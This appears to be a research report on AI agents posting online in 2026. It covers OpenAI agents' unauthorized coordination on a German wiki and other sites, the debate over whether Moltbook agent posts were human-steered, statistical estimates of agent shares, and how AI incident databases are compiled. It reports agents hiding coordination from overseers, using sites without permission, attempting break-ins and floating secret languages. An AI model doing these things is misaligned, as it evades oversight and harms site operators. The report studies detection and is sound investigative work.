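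**Whose agents were they?** According to Fortune (2026), about half of the names referred to OpenAI. This is weak evidence, since a prankster could also type "OpenAI". About 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 DseWiki edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Addresses are harder to fake than names at that scale, but Azure has many other customers, so the addresses are better evidence of a common origin than of which company ran the agents. collusion.wiki also records agents using addresses from Amazon's cloud, another hosting company and Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

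OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* still describes them only as "apparently linked to OpenAI".

Outsiders could examine the addresses only because the wiki publishes them. Reddit and X do not, so volunteers who found a similar group there would have had the names and the text but could not have calculated the 98.5% figure.

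The researchers could read the agents' posts but not the private reasoning behind them, which OpenAI holds. They don't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. It is also unclear how so many agents chose the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, so new agents already knew the site. If he is right, agents can gather on one site without being told to, and their gathering there is as much evidence of shared training as of a shared plan.

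### Searching for more of the same

Within hours of the first news report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing other sites where agents had posted. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he had his own AI agent search the published data for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on Discord who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

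Other counts from the same days are lower. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, drew on overlapping groups of investigators. The investigators used three main clues:

- text identical to text on DseWiki, posted on another site at around the same time
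- the same or very similar usernames
- attempts to answer the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa

In some cases they could also trace the activity to Azure. Reuters could not verify each claim individually, but everyone it interviewed agreed that the total was more than ten.

Much of this is still unconfirmed. According to Axios, most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, and nobody has traced most of the sites to a company. At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The identical strings are good evidence if they date from May or June, when almost nobody else could have known them. After the researchers put their data online on September 4, anyone could copy a strange username onto an old wiki as a joke, so later posts are weaker evidence.

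Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined the records of a public service that scans web pages for security threats. They found about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents, and evidence of agent activity from at least March 6, two months before the first edits in the collusion.wiki timeline. Shared targets helped them link at least some of the scans to the groups that others had attributed to OpenAI. For example, on May 28 the agents were targeting Data USA, a website of American statistics, and "DataUSA" also appears in the titles of pages that agents created on DseWiki. Cable and colleagues grade part of their evidence as only moderately certain.

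The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated, none on pages that general readers see. The foundation also found failed attempts to break into a note-taking tool and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. This is stronger evidence than a matching username because a platform can check records that volunteers can't. But the foundation said it had looked for agents like those in the earlier reports, "focusing on those operated by OpenAI".

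All of these searches except the first began with something investigators already knew about OpenAI's agents. They are good at finding the same agents in new places, and the growing list of sites shows how far those agents got, but not how many other groups exist. Agents from another company, with other names and tasks, would match none of the clues.

Agents in a debate about AI would be even harder to find this way. They would have ordinary usernames and would post where thousands of people already do, on a site that keeps its network records private. The DseWiki agents wrote to one another publicly on a site with almost no human visitors, and it still took about three months for anyone outside OpenAI to recognize what they were.

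## Can an agent acting by itself be told from one that a person is steering?

Investigators can sometimes tell the two apart if they find out who owns the agent and what the owner stands to gain. It is much harder to tell from the content or timing of the agent's posts. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is the best place to test this because AI agents are supposed to run all the accounts there. Investigators can mostly skip the question of whether an account is a bot and focus on who decided what it would say.

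### The posts about secret languages

Within days of Moltbook's opening, people were sharing screenshots of agents that seemed to be plotting. In one, an agent asked whether agents should invent a language humans could not understand. In another, an agent said they needed private spaces. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) cites a New York Post headline, "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall". Elon Musk saw it as the early stages of the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, was also impressed, though Fortune reported that he later called the site a "dumpster fire".

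Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, traced three of the most popular screenshots. Two led to people marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist, according to Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. Brown says only that the post may never have existed, which is safer because someone could have removed it.

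The link to a messaging app shows that the owner had a motive, but not that the owner wrote the post. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar case in which Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known agents on the forum, campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and recommended an app its owner had built. Alexander thought the agent was probably being too loyal to its owner, "maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering". Either way, the campaign was poor evidence that AI systems want to hide from people.

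The post that Karpathy shared also called for private spaces. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's finding that a human pretending to be a bot wrote it. Complex reports that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, says he wrote the post in 20 minutes. But Desmarais's *AI or human?* describes Girnus's post as a manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans", which sounds like a different post. The post that Karpathy shared complained about "whoever's watching the feed", and the account Eudaemon_0 complained about humans watching the feed in nearly the same words. If the post came from that account, its author could have been the account's owner or an agent promoting the owner's product.

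Posing as an agent on Moltbook was easy. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the site's database was open to anyone and contained the keys to every agent's account, so anyone who found it could post as any agent. Moltbook fixed this after Wiz reported it, but nobody can say how many earlier posts came from people who had used the keys. The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The average number of agents each person had posting was lower, because Luo and colleagues found only 20,894 agents that had posted anything by February 2.

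Verification did not help much either. An account on the forum claimed to be Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Grok's real Twitter account confirmed the claim. According to Astral Codex Ten, a person later admitted to setting this up with an exploit.

Even if nobody had steered the posts, they would have been weak evidence of a plot. Kahn interviewed Dhruv Batra, who took part in a 2017 Facebook experiment in which bots learning to negotiate drifted away from English. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in fear, but the researchers had only adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. The Moltbook agents were no longer learning, but their training data included science fiction, Reddit threads and probably the coverage of Batra's experiment. Batra points out that once one agent posts about robot consciousness, other agents read the post and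 write similar ones.

### Measuring the gaps between posts

Li looked for a method that would work on thousands of accounts without tracing each owner. An OpenClaw agent left to its four-hour Moltbook schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post immediately makes the intervals less even. Li measured how even the intervals were with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their average.

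Suppose that two agents each post six times in 20 hours, leaving five gaps.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between posts, in hours | 4, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 14, 1, 4 |
| Average gap | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 5.2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.08 | 1.29 |

For agent B, the gaps differ from the average by −3.5, −3.5, 10, −3 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 133.5, so their average is 26.7, and the square root of that is about 5.2. Dividing by 4 gives 1.29. Li classes accounts below 0.5 as regular, those above 1.0 as irregular and the rest as mixed, so agent A is regular and agent B is irregular.

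The results changed between versions of the paper. News coverage, including the article by Desmarais, used the first version. The latest version covers 226,938 posts from the forum's first two weeks, but its abstract and some of its results still contain the older numbers.

| | Earlier figures | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with enough posts to classify | 7,807 (at least three posts) | 9,838 (at least five posts) |
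| Regular | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Irregular | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The share of accounts showing signs of human involvement rose from about a third to more than half when Li followed the forum for four more days and required more posts from each account. Some accounts that had looked regular over a short period turned out not to be. The share of accounts that looked regular ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% across three-day windows. In the earlier analysis, threads started by irregular accounts drew fewer comments on average than those started by regular accounts (21.8 against 24.8), but in the later one they drew more (24.3 against 14.7).

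The classification also leaves out the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times. Li says the project took less than three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### The shutdown

Li used a shutdown to check whether timing reflects human involvement. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, for about 44 hours by Li's account, and reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the most involved owners came back first, so irregular timing is a sign of steering.

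The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 36.9% seems to be left over from the earlier version. In the latest figures, 54.8% of accounts are irregular. If the 87.7% still holds, the gap is about a third smaller.

The shutdown itself could also have made accounts irregular. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, with 18 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. The average gap would be 6.1 hours and the standard deviation 8.9, giving a coefficient of variation of 1.46. The agent would count as irregular even though nobody had steered it. Li mentions discarding only gaps shorter than a second, so the shutdown could have had this effect on any account that posted both before and after it, as many early returners presumably did.

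Even without that problem, a quick return shows only that the owner noticed the outage, and an attentive owner may reconnect an agent and then leave it alone. The paper is also inconsistent about who returned first. In one passage it was the steered agents, but in another, regular agents resumed before human operators did because they needed no manual setup. Li dates the shutdown from January 31 to February 3, which would make it about 68 hours long. A length of 44 hours fits only the February 1 start date in the paper's introduction.

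### Where the viral topics began

Li then looked for the first account to raise each of six topics that had attracted attention, and measured how much less common each topic became after the shutdown.

| Topic | Timing of the first account to raise it | Fall in the topic's share of posts after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism, a joke religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
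| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts to classify | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify | 1.6-fold |

None of the six topics began with a clearly regular account, and Li infers that the claims of consciousness and the anti-human manifestos were probably human performances. Several of them may have been, given what Stewart and others found, but the table adds little evidence for this. Only 15.3% of classifiable accounts were regular, so if the four classifiable topics had started with accounts picked at random, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none was regular.

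Li also identified the first accounts by searching for keywords, which doesn't necessarily find where an idea came from. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. A fall after the shutdown isn't necessarily a sign of human steering either. Talk of "my human" fell nearly fourfold, even though Li attributes that phrase to the forum's instructions, which suggested it to every agent.

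The evidence is mixed on whether a person steered the agent that founded Crustafarianism. Li thinks the founding post is so deliberately absurd that a human probably composed it, but current language models can easily write that sort of parody. Astral Codex Ten reports that the agent's owner said the founding happened "while I slept". But an owner can give detailed instructions before going to bed, and Alexander suspected human help because most of the agents' other projects fizzled out quickly.

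The timing method could not classify the first account to raise secret languages, the topic that had caused most of the alarm. Stewart learned more about that topic by checking who owned the accounts.

### Regular posts on somebody's orders

Nobody has tested the timing method on agents whose owners' actions are known. Li concedes this and suggests an experiment in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. Promotional language and other features of the posts seemed to confirm the timing results in the earlier analysis, but had no significant link to them in the later one.

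An agent can also wake on schedule without posting on schedule. Suppose that it visits every four hours and finds something worth posting on a share *p* of its visits, at random. The number of visits from one post to the next then averages 1/*p*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so

coefficient of variation = √(1 − *p*).

An agent that posts on half of its visits scores about 0.71, and one that posts on a quarter scores 0.87. An agent would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits to count as regular. But the forum instructed agents to put engagement ahead of writing new posts, and Li left comments out of the calculation. Many agents that nobody was steering would therefore fall into the mixed group, and a single outage could push them into the irregular one.

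It is just as easy to mistake a steered agent for one acting by itself. If an operator writes posts in advance and schedules them for every four hours, the intervals between them have a coefficient of variation of zero. Li argues that keeping up such a rhythm takes sustained effort, but that is true only for someone posting by hand.

Mechanical timing is weak evidence that an agent is acting by itself, as four Moltbook accounts show. They wrote 131,399 comments, which was 32% of the comments in Li's first sample but only about 3.4% of the 3.86 million that agents posted in the forum's first two weeks. They posted 99.8% of their comments with a readable timestamp on a single day, February 5, and usually commented on new posts with few upvotes, about 12 minutes after the posts appeared. Li concludes from the gaps of about 12 seconds between their comments that one person was running all four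 accounts. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, though, and Li concedes that this might point to several operators.

10a Labs found two spam campaigns on the forum that together peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Neither an agent visiting every four hours nor a person typing would post that fast, so somebody had written a program to flood the site.

Timing also can't show who wrote an agent's standing instructions. An agent whose persona file tells it to argue that AI deserves rights will do so on a regular schedule, whoever wrote the file. For the same reason, 59 hours of steady work could not show who chose the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer.

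Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's verdict that even the posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy". One of the magazine's sources, Cobus Greyling of the agent company Kore.ai, said that nothing on the site happens "without explicit human direction". He is right that people set up the agents, but his claim goes too far if it means that they dictate every post. According to Desmarais, Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, maintains that people can influence the agents but the agents make their own decisions. Both descriptions could fit an agent whose owner chose its personality in January and hasn't looked at it since.

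The problem persisted after the first wave of attention passed. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied posts from April and May in which agents spoke as a group about what AI agents are owed or what threatens them. Of the 227 authors in the main analysis, 26 made all such claims, and two of those 26 made 44% of them. Readers could easily mistake these claims for a mood among agents in general. Cha and Kim say that their data cannot distinguish authors who are pursuing a strategy from busy accounts whose prompts or training incline them to write this way. They also could not verify that the accounts weren't human. A language model coded the posts. When a second model checked a sample of 50 that the first had marked as strong claims, it agreed on only 19.

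### Agents that echo their owners

The study by Luo and colleagues, which matched agents with their owners' Twitter accounts, is evidence that comparing an agent's posts with its owner's won't reveal whether the owner is steering it. The comparison would work if steered agents sounded like their owners and other agents did not. Agents in the study resembled their owners on 37 of 43 features, including how often they discussed cryptocurrency and how negative they sounded, but the resemblance was weak. The correlations had a median of about 0.07 and a maximum of 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For comparison, earlier work cited in the study put the consistency of one person's style across two platforms at about 0.10 to 0.15.

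Some of that resemblance could come from owners who were writing the posts themselves. To check, Luo and colleagues removed agents that looked human-controlled and repeated the analysis. They did this in two ways:

- The first method counted warning signs, such as few posts overnight or more than 12 hours without activity, and removed agents with at least three of four. It flagged 942 agents, or 8.8%.
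- The second used Li's cutoff, removing agents with a coefficient of variation above 1.0. It flagged 2,142, or 20.1%.

The gap between 8.8% and 20.1% reflects how much the answer depends on the method. Both percentages also understate steering among the agents that could be judged, because each method needs at least three posts and only 4,197 of the 10,659 agents had that many. Among those, the methods flagged about 22% and 51%. The second figure is close to Li's 54.8%, as expected with the same cutoff, so it doesn't independently confirm Li's result.

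The first method measures night in US Eastern time, so a person posting by hand during the day in Shanghai would seem to be active overnight, like a machine. Luo and colleagues also note that the posts in their sample were spread almost evenly around the clock, with 26.9% between midnight and 8 a.m. They take this as a sign of automation, but people posting from many time zones would produce much the same pattern.

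The resemblance remained in 36 of the 37 features after the first removal and in 32 after the second, and the five that lost it had been among the weakest. But about three quarters of the agents left after the second removal had posted too rarely to be tested, so some may have been people. The researchers also split the sample in two by each of 18 other signs of automation. In every half, between 26 and 36 of the 43 features showed a resemblance.

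If agents pick up their owners' habits from everyday use, an agent that shares its owner's opinions about AI may not have been told to promote them. Cases of apparent marketing are also harder to judge, because an agent that has spent weeks helping its owner build a messaging app could easily mention messaging apps without being told to.

The private information that agents revealed about their owners is better evidence of unsteered posting. Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for such information and found it in posts by 34.6% of the agents, including details of owners' jobs, locations, debts and illnesses. An automatic classifier labeled 47% of the posts containing such details as negative or mocking. One agent wrote that its human was broke and that the courts had seized his bank accounts. Few people would dictate that about themselves, so posts like these probably came from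 agents choosing their own words.

The anecdotes that agents post may not be true. Brown quotes an owner who said his agent had posted about a conversation with him that never took place, and who guessed that most of the forum's anecdotes were also made up. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent that said it used to spend weeks debating software design, though OpenClaw agents had barely existed for that long. Alexander suggests asking whether a post has real causes, such as a project the agent is working on, and real effects on what the agent does elsewhere. An owner can check this, but a reader who sees only the forum usually can't.

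## How many participants are agents, and can the share be measured?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of the participants in public debate about AI behavior are agents. Estimates of how much online text comes from language models range from about 2% of Reddit replies to more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts, but people using chatbots write much of that text. Researchers could estimate the share of agents even with an error-prone detector, but only if they knew how often it makes mistakes in the community they are studying.

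### From flagged accounts to a true share

Suppose 2,000 accounts argue about an AI incident and 100 of them are agents. A detector with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 13%, close to what Orenstein and Birman reported for LSABRE, would flag 85 of the 100 agents and 247 of the 1,900 humans. Only 85 of its 332 flags, about one in four, would be correct.

The 332 flagged accounts are 16.6% of the total, more than three times the true share of 5%. An analyst can correct for this without knowing which flags are wrong. Every flagged account is either an agent that the detector caught or a human that it wrongly flagged, so

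flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share).

Rearranging this gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

In the example, that is (16.6% − 13%) ÷ (85% − 13%) = 3.6 ÷ 72 = 5%, which is correct. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies it to scientific papers, taking the false positive rate from papers written between 2020 and 2022 and assuming that the detector misses nothing.

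The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it. The same 332 flags imply very different numbers of agents if the false positive rate in this community isn't 13%:

| Actual false positive rate | Implied share of agents | Implied number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8% | 176 |
| 13% | 5.0% | 100 |
| 16% | 0.9% | 17 |
| 17% | −0.6% | Impossible |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimated share of agents is negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the assumed false positive rate. In that case, the assumed rate is too high for this community, or chance has produced unusually few flags.

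A mistake about recall matters less here. If the detector really catches 75% of agents instead of 85%, the implied share rises only from 5% to 5.8%. A stricter detector is more sensitive to mistakes about recall and less sensitive to mistakes about false positives. One that catches half of the agents and wrongly flags one human in 1,000 would flag about 52 accounts. Doubling its false positive rate would barely change the estimate, but if it really caught only a quarter of the agents, the true share would be 10%, not 5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of other AI agents, describes an extreme case in which the checker flagged nothing in one batch, and no formula can recover the true rate from zero flags.

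### Why the false positive rate shifts

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a detector to flag 1% of human-written text in a standard test set. On web pages archived before 2022, when language models wrote almost nothing online, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These flags were almost certainly errors, because a stronger commercial detector flagged just 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), by contrast, reports only 5 flags among 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces from before ChatGPT.

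**Second-language writers.** Detectors may also have trouble with comments by people writing in a second language. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Authors in Brazil averaged 0.59, those in Pakistan 0.52 and those in India 0.51, compared with 0.49 in the United States and 0.48 in the United Kingdom. People may rely more on chatbots when they write in a second language, or the detector may misread their prose. A Substack user quoted in theslowai's *Why AI Generated Comments Weaken Real Writing* was happy to have AI correct their mistakes because English was not their first language. Under either explanation, the detector flags a human, who could then be miscounted as an agent.

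**People who edit with chatbots.** When the aim is to count agents, flagging these people is a false positive. Suppose in the example that one human in 24 polishes every comment with a chatbot, and that the detector flags those people as often as it flags agents. That alone raises the false positive rate from 13% to 16%, which cuts the implied share of agents from 5% to 0.9%. Posts from 2021 can't reveal this problem because they predate ChatGPT.

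**Technical forums.** *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) found more machine-written text in Reddit communities devoted to technical knowledge than in others. In r/askscience, it reached 6.3% of the comments analyzed in July 2023. Some members were probably pasting in chatbot answers. But the detection tool looks for wording that a language model would be likely to choose, so it may also flag careful human explanations, which use standard terms in a standard order. Forums about AI are technical and international, and many of their members use chatbots, so a false positive rate measured elsewhere is a poor guide to them.

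### Estimates of AI-written text

The two best surveys of the web produced different estimates. Both drew random samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and relied mainly on the same open detector from Pangram, a company that sells detection software. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) flagged 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of pages in all languages (range 22.9% to 24.4%) and 33% of English pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026.

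Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the flagged share, but this difference explains little of the gap between their estimates. The Pew Research Center, which published the lower figure, found that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false positive rate and a recall of 72%, about what Visokay and colleagues measured on fully AI-written English, the correction raises Pew's 10% only to about 13%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the cutoffs. Pew's cutoff flagged far fewer old pages, so it was evidently stricter and would have missed more of the lightly edited text. The narrow range around 24% therefore doesn't account for disagreement about how much editing counts.

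For social media, the largest recent figures come from Pangram and GPTZero, two companies whose browser extensions scan posts as people scroll. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* describes about a million posts that Pangram's users agreed to share. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* and Fortune (2026) break down Pangram's results by post length. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports what GPTZero's users saw between July and October 2026.

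| Platform | GPTZero, all posts | Pangram, 50 to 250 words | Pangram, over 250 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | 30% | 41% |
| X | 13% | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | About 5% | 3% | 13% |

Among posts over 250 words, Pangram's lowest share was on Substack, at about 10%, according to The Decoder.

People who install an AI detector are not a random sample of readers. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, thinks the company's figures are a lower bound because these people probably block AI posters. That is plausible, but others may have installed the extension because their feeds were already full of AI text. Spero puts Pangram's false positive rate at about one in 10,000. If he is right, missed AI text is the bigger source of error. GPTZero missed the fox8 bots in 2023, though it has presumably improved since.

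The extensions also measure what people see, which differs from what people post. Wu and colleagues found that LinkedIn users got more reactions and comments on their posts with higher AI scores than on their other posts, so AI text probably makes up a larger share of readers' feeds than of the site as a whole.

La Cava and colleagues avoided the problem of volunteers by using complete records of 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only if it had at least 250 tokens and the detector was at least 99% confident. The highest monthly share in any community was about 8.5%, in r/teenagers. Discussion forums had the lowest shares, and r/politics never exceeded 1.3%. These strict rules left out three quarters of the comments and probably missed much AI text among the rest. They may also have counted some human comments as machine-written, since La Cava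 and colleagues describe r/teenagers as consistently high across the whole period, which began almost a year before ChatGPT's release. More recently, Pangram found that 98% of Reddit replies were human-written, according to The Decoder.

Evidence about Hacker News is thinner. Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) compared about 700 comments from new accounts with about 700 recent comments from the whole site. Em-dashes, arrows and similar symbols appeared in 17.5% of the new accounts' comments and 1.8% of the others. If 1.8% is the rate for human writers and every AI comment contains such a symbol, the correction formula gives an AI share of about 16% for the new accounts' comments. If only half of AI comments contain one, the estimate is about 32%. Both estimates are valid only if new human members punctuate like established ones, which Marginalia did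 not test.

New accounts also mentioned AI more often (18.7% of comments against 11.8%), so they may be especially common in debates about AI. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf ran the site's top stories for February 2026 through Pangram and checked the flagged ones by hand, but this measures the linked articles, not the commenters.

No comparable estimate seems to exist for public consultations, in which governments invite comments on proposed rules. The nearest work that Wu and colleagues cite covers consumer complaints, press releases and job postings.

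Since a language model writes everything an agent posts, a sound estimate of AI-written text is an upper limit on the share of posts by agents. The true share could be far lower, because people also post AI-written text. LinkedIn has the most AI text in the table, but its users mostly post under their real names, and Pangram concluded that people are more willing to use AI to write their posts there than on anonymous sites.

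### Counts of automated accounts

Figures for automated accounts are older, and they mix agents with simple scripts and with fake accounts that people run. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) cites X's disclosure that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" daily users, meaning those who can see advertising. The same paper uses a labeled dataset in which bots are 43% of accounts. That percentage depends on which accounts were collected, so it does not contradict X's figure, and neither is an estimate of agents. Another common figure, that 9% to 15% of Twitter users are bots, dates from 2017, as *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) notes.

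Platforms also publish counts of what they block. LinkedIn says it stops hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, according to Fortune. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* that Reddit's systems block about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. These counts can rise because spam increases or because filters improve.

Traffic figures are even less direct evidence of how many participants are agents. Fortune (2026) cites data from the internet company Cloudflare in which bots made 61.9% of requests, but a program that collects pages for a search engine can make thousands of requests without posting a comment.

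An audit of 4,929 Substack comments comes closest to identifying agents. According to its description, quoted by Downes (2026), real people were using AI agents to comment on their behalf. The audit used "live Turing tests" and "canary traps". The traps were probably planted details that a program would repeat and a person would ignore. Such tests can show that a program is running an account. But the description gives the number of comments examined but not the share of agents, and an audit of one corner of Substack would not produce a figure for the whole site. Downes also suspected that AI had written much of the audit article, though he admitted he couldn't prove it.

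### What a sound estimate would need

Researchers would first have to define the debate, for example as every comment on a list of threads about AI incidents, and then sample accounts from it at random. Platform averages are no substitute, because AI use varies by topic. In Wu and colleagues' data, the people who used the most AI wrote less about politics and more about science and technology than those who used the least. Researchers would also have to say whether they are counting accounts or comments. If 5% of accounts are agents and each posts four times as often as a human, agents write about 17% of the comments.

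The detector's error rates have to be measured in the community being studied. Comments from before 2022 can show how often it wrongly flags human writing that uses the forum's jargon and mix of languages. To measure the effect of chatbot editing, researchers would also need comments from current members they know are human, including some who write in a second language and some who use chatbots. Recall, the share of agents that the detector catches, is harder to measure because agents that researchers build may not resemble the ones that real operators run.

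The estimated share should be a range. In the example, suppose researchers had measured the 13% false positive rate on 200 known humans. The usual 95% margin of error would put the true rate between about 8% and 18%, and the share of agents between 0% and 11%. With 2,000 known humans, the share would be between 3% and 7%. Including uncertainty about recall would widen both ranges for the share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. It includes this kind of uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied data and error rates.

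A range of 0% to 11% would not show whether any agents took part in the debate, but it would be enough to reject the claim that most participants were bots.

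## What does the public record of AI incidents rest on?

The public record of AI incidents rests mostly on news articles and screenshots posted on X. Editors or language models decide which ones to count, and they mainly judge whether a story is clear and plausible, not whether it is true. The largest count from social media, by the Loss of Control Observatory, does not examine the accounts behind the posts, so a post by an undetected AI agent could be counted as an incident.

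### A catalog that people edit

The AI Incident Database is a public catalog modeled on the shared list of known software flaws that security specialists use. Anyone can submit a source, and the database invites submissions even from people who doubt that an event qualifies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors handle these submissions. Editors separate reports, which are source documents such as news articles, from incidents, which are the editors' short summaries of single events. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and whether at least one source clearly supports the date, the system, the mechanism and the harm. They add later articles about the same event to the existing entry.

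The guide's governing principle is that the database records "publicly documented allegations" without settling every factual claim, so many titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly". One source can be enough for an entry, and its author can be anonymous. An agent's fabricated story could enter the database through a journalist who believed it or a blog post that somebody submitted. The main protection is an editor's skepticism. Publication in a respected outlet doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Ars Technica printed quotations that an AI had made up.

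Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable, because editors work from other people's incomplete accounts. For example, an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse families of fraud in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but it is unclear when its faulty components came into use or when the harm ended. It is also unclear whether a chatbot error that affects thousands of users in the same way should count as one incident or many.

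The number of entries depends on what editors have had time to research. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and worked backward through the local press. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. Only 11 of the 148 are in his category for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

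### A monitor that models run

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that covers far more events with far less human work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents (AI caused harm), hazards (AI could plausibly cause harm), or neither. The models then classify each article individually, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the summary from three articles in prominent outlets and decides whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

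The OECD does not verify the news reports its AI incident monitor uses, and its published method includes no human review of individual entries. In autumn 2026, the monitor listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, whose numbering had reached 1,668 by September. Part of the difference comes from the OECD's broad labeling. For example, its monitor classes job cuts at Barclays as an AI incident because the bank said AI had made some work more efficient.

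An agent's invention can reach this monitor only if a news outlet publishes it, but after that there is little to stop it. The monitor also makes mistakes without any help from an agent. It has at least three entries for the takeover of DseWiki, which happened in 2026:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start to May 2023.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the event to spring 2024.
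- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no date in its summary and combines the event with the attack on Hugging Face.

The OECD's method explains the duplicates. Its program adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the program is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. The entry that includes Hugging Face also mentions an EU investigation, so it probably came from later coverage. The wrong years are harder to explain. News stories often leave out the year, as Fortune did when it wrote that moderators began deleting pages "in June", and a model may have guessed it.

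The same entry's explanation describes the wiki as "critical online infrastructure", although people had almost stopped editing it. By contrast, the AI Incident Database's human editors recorded the event on its *DSEWiki* page as one incident with three reports, and with the correct year (May 24, 2026).

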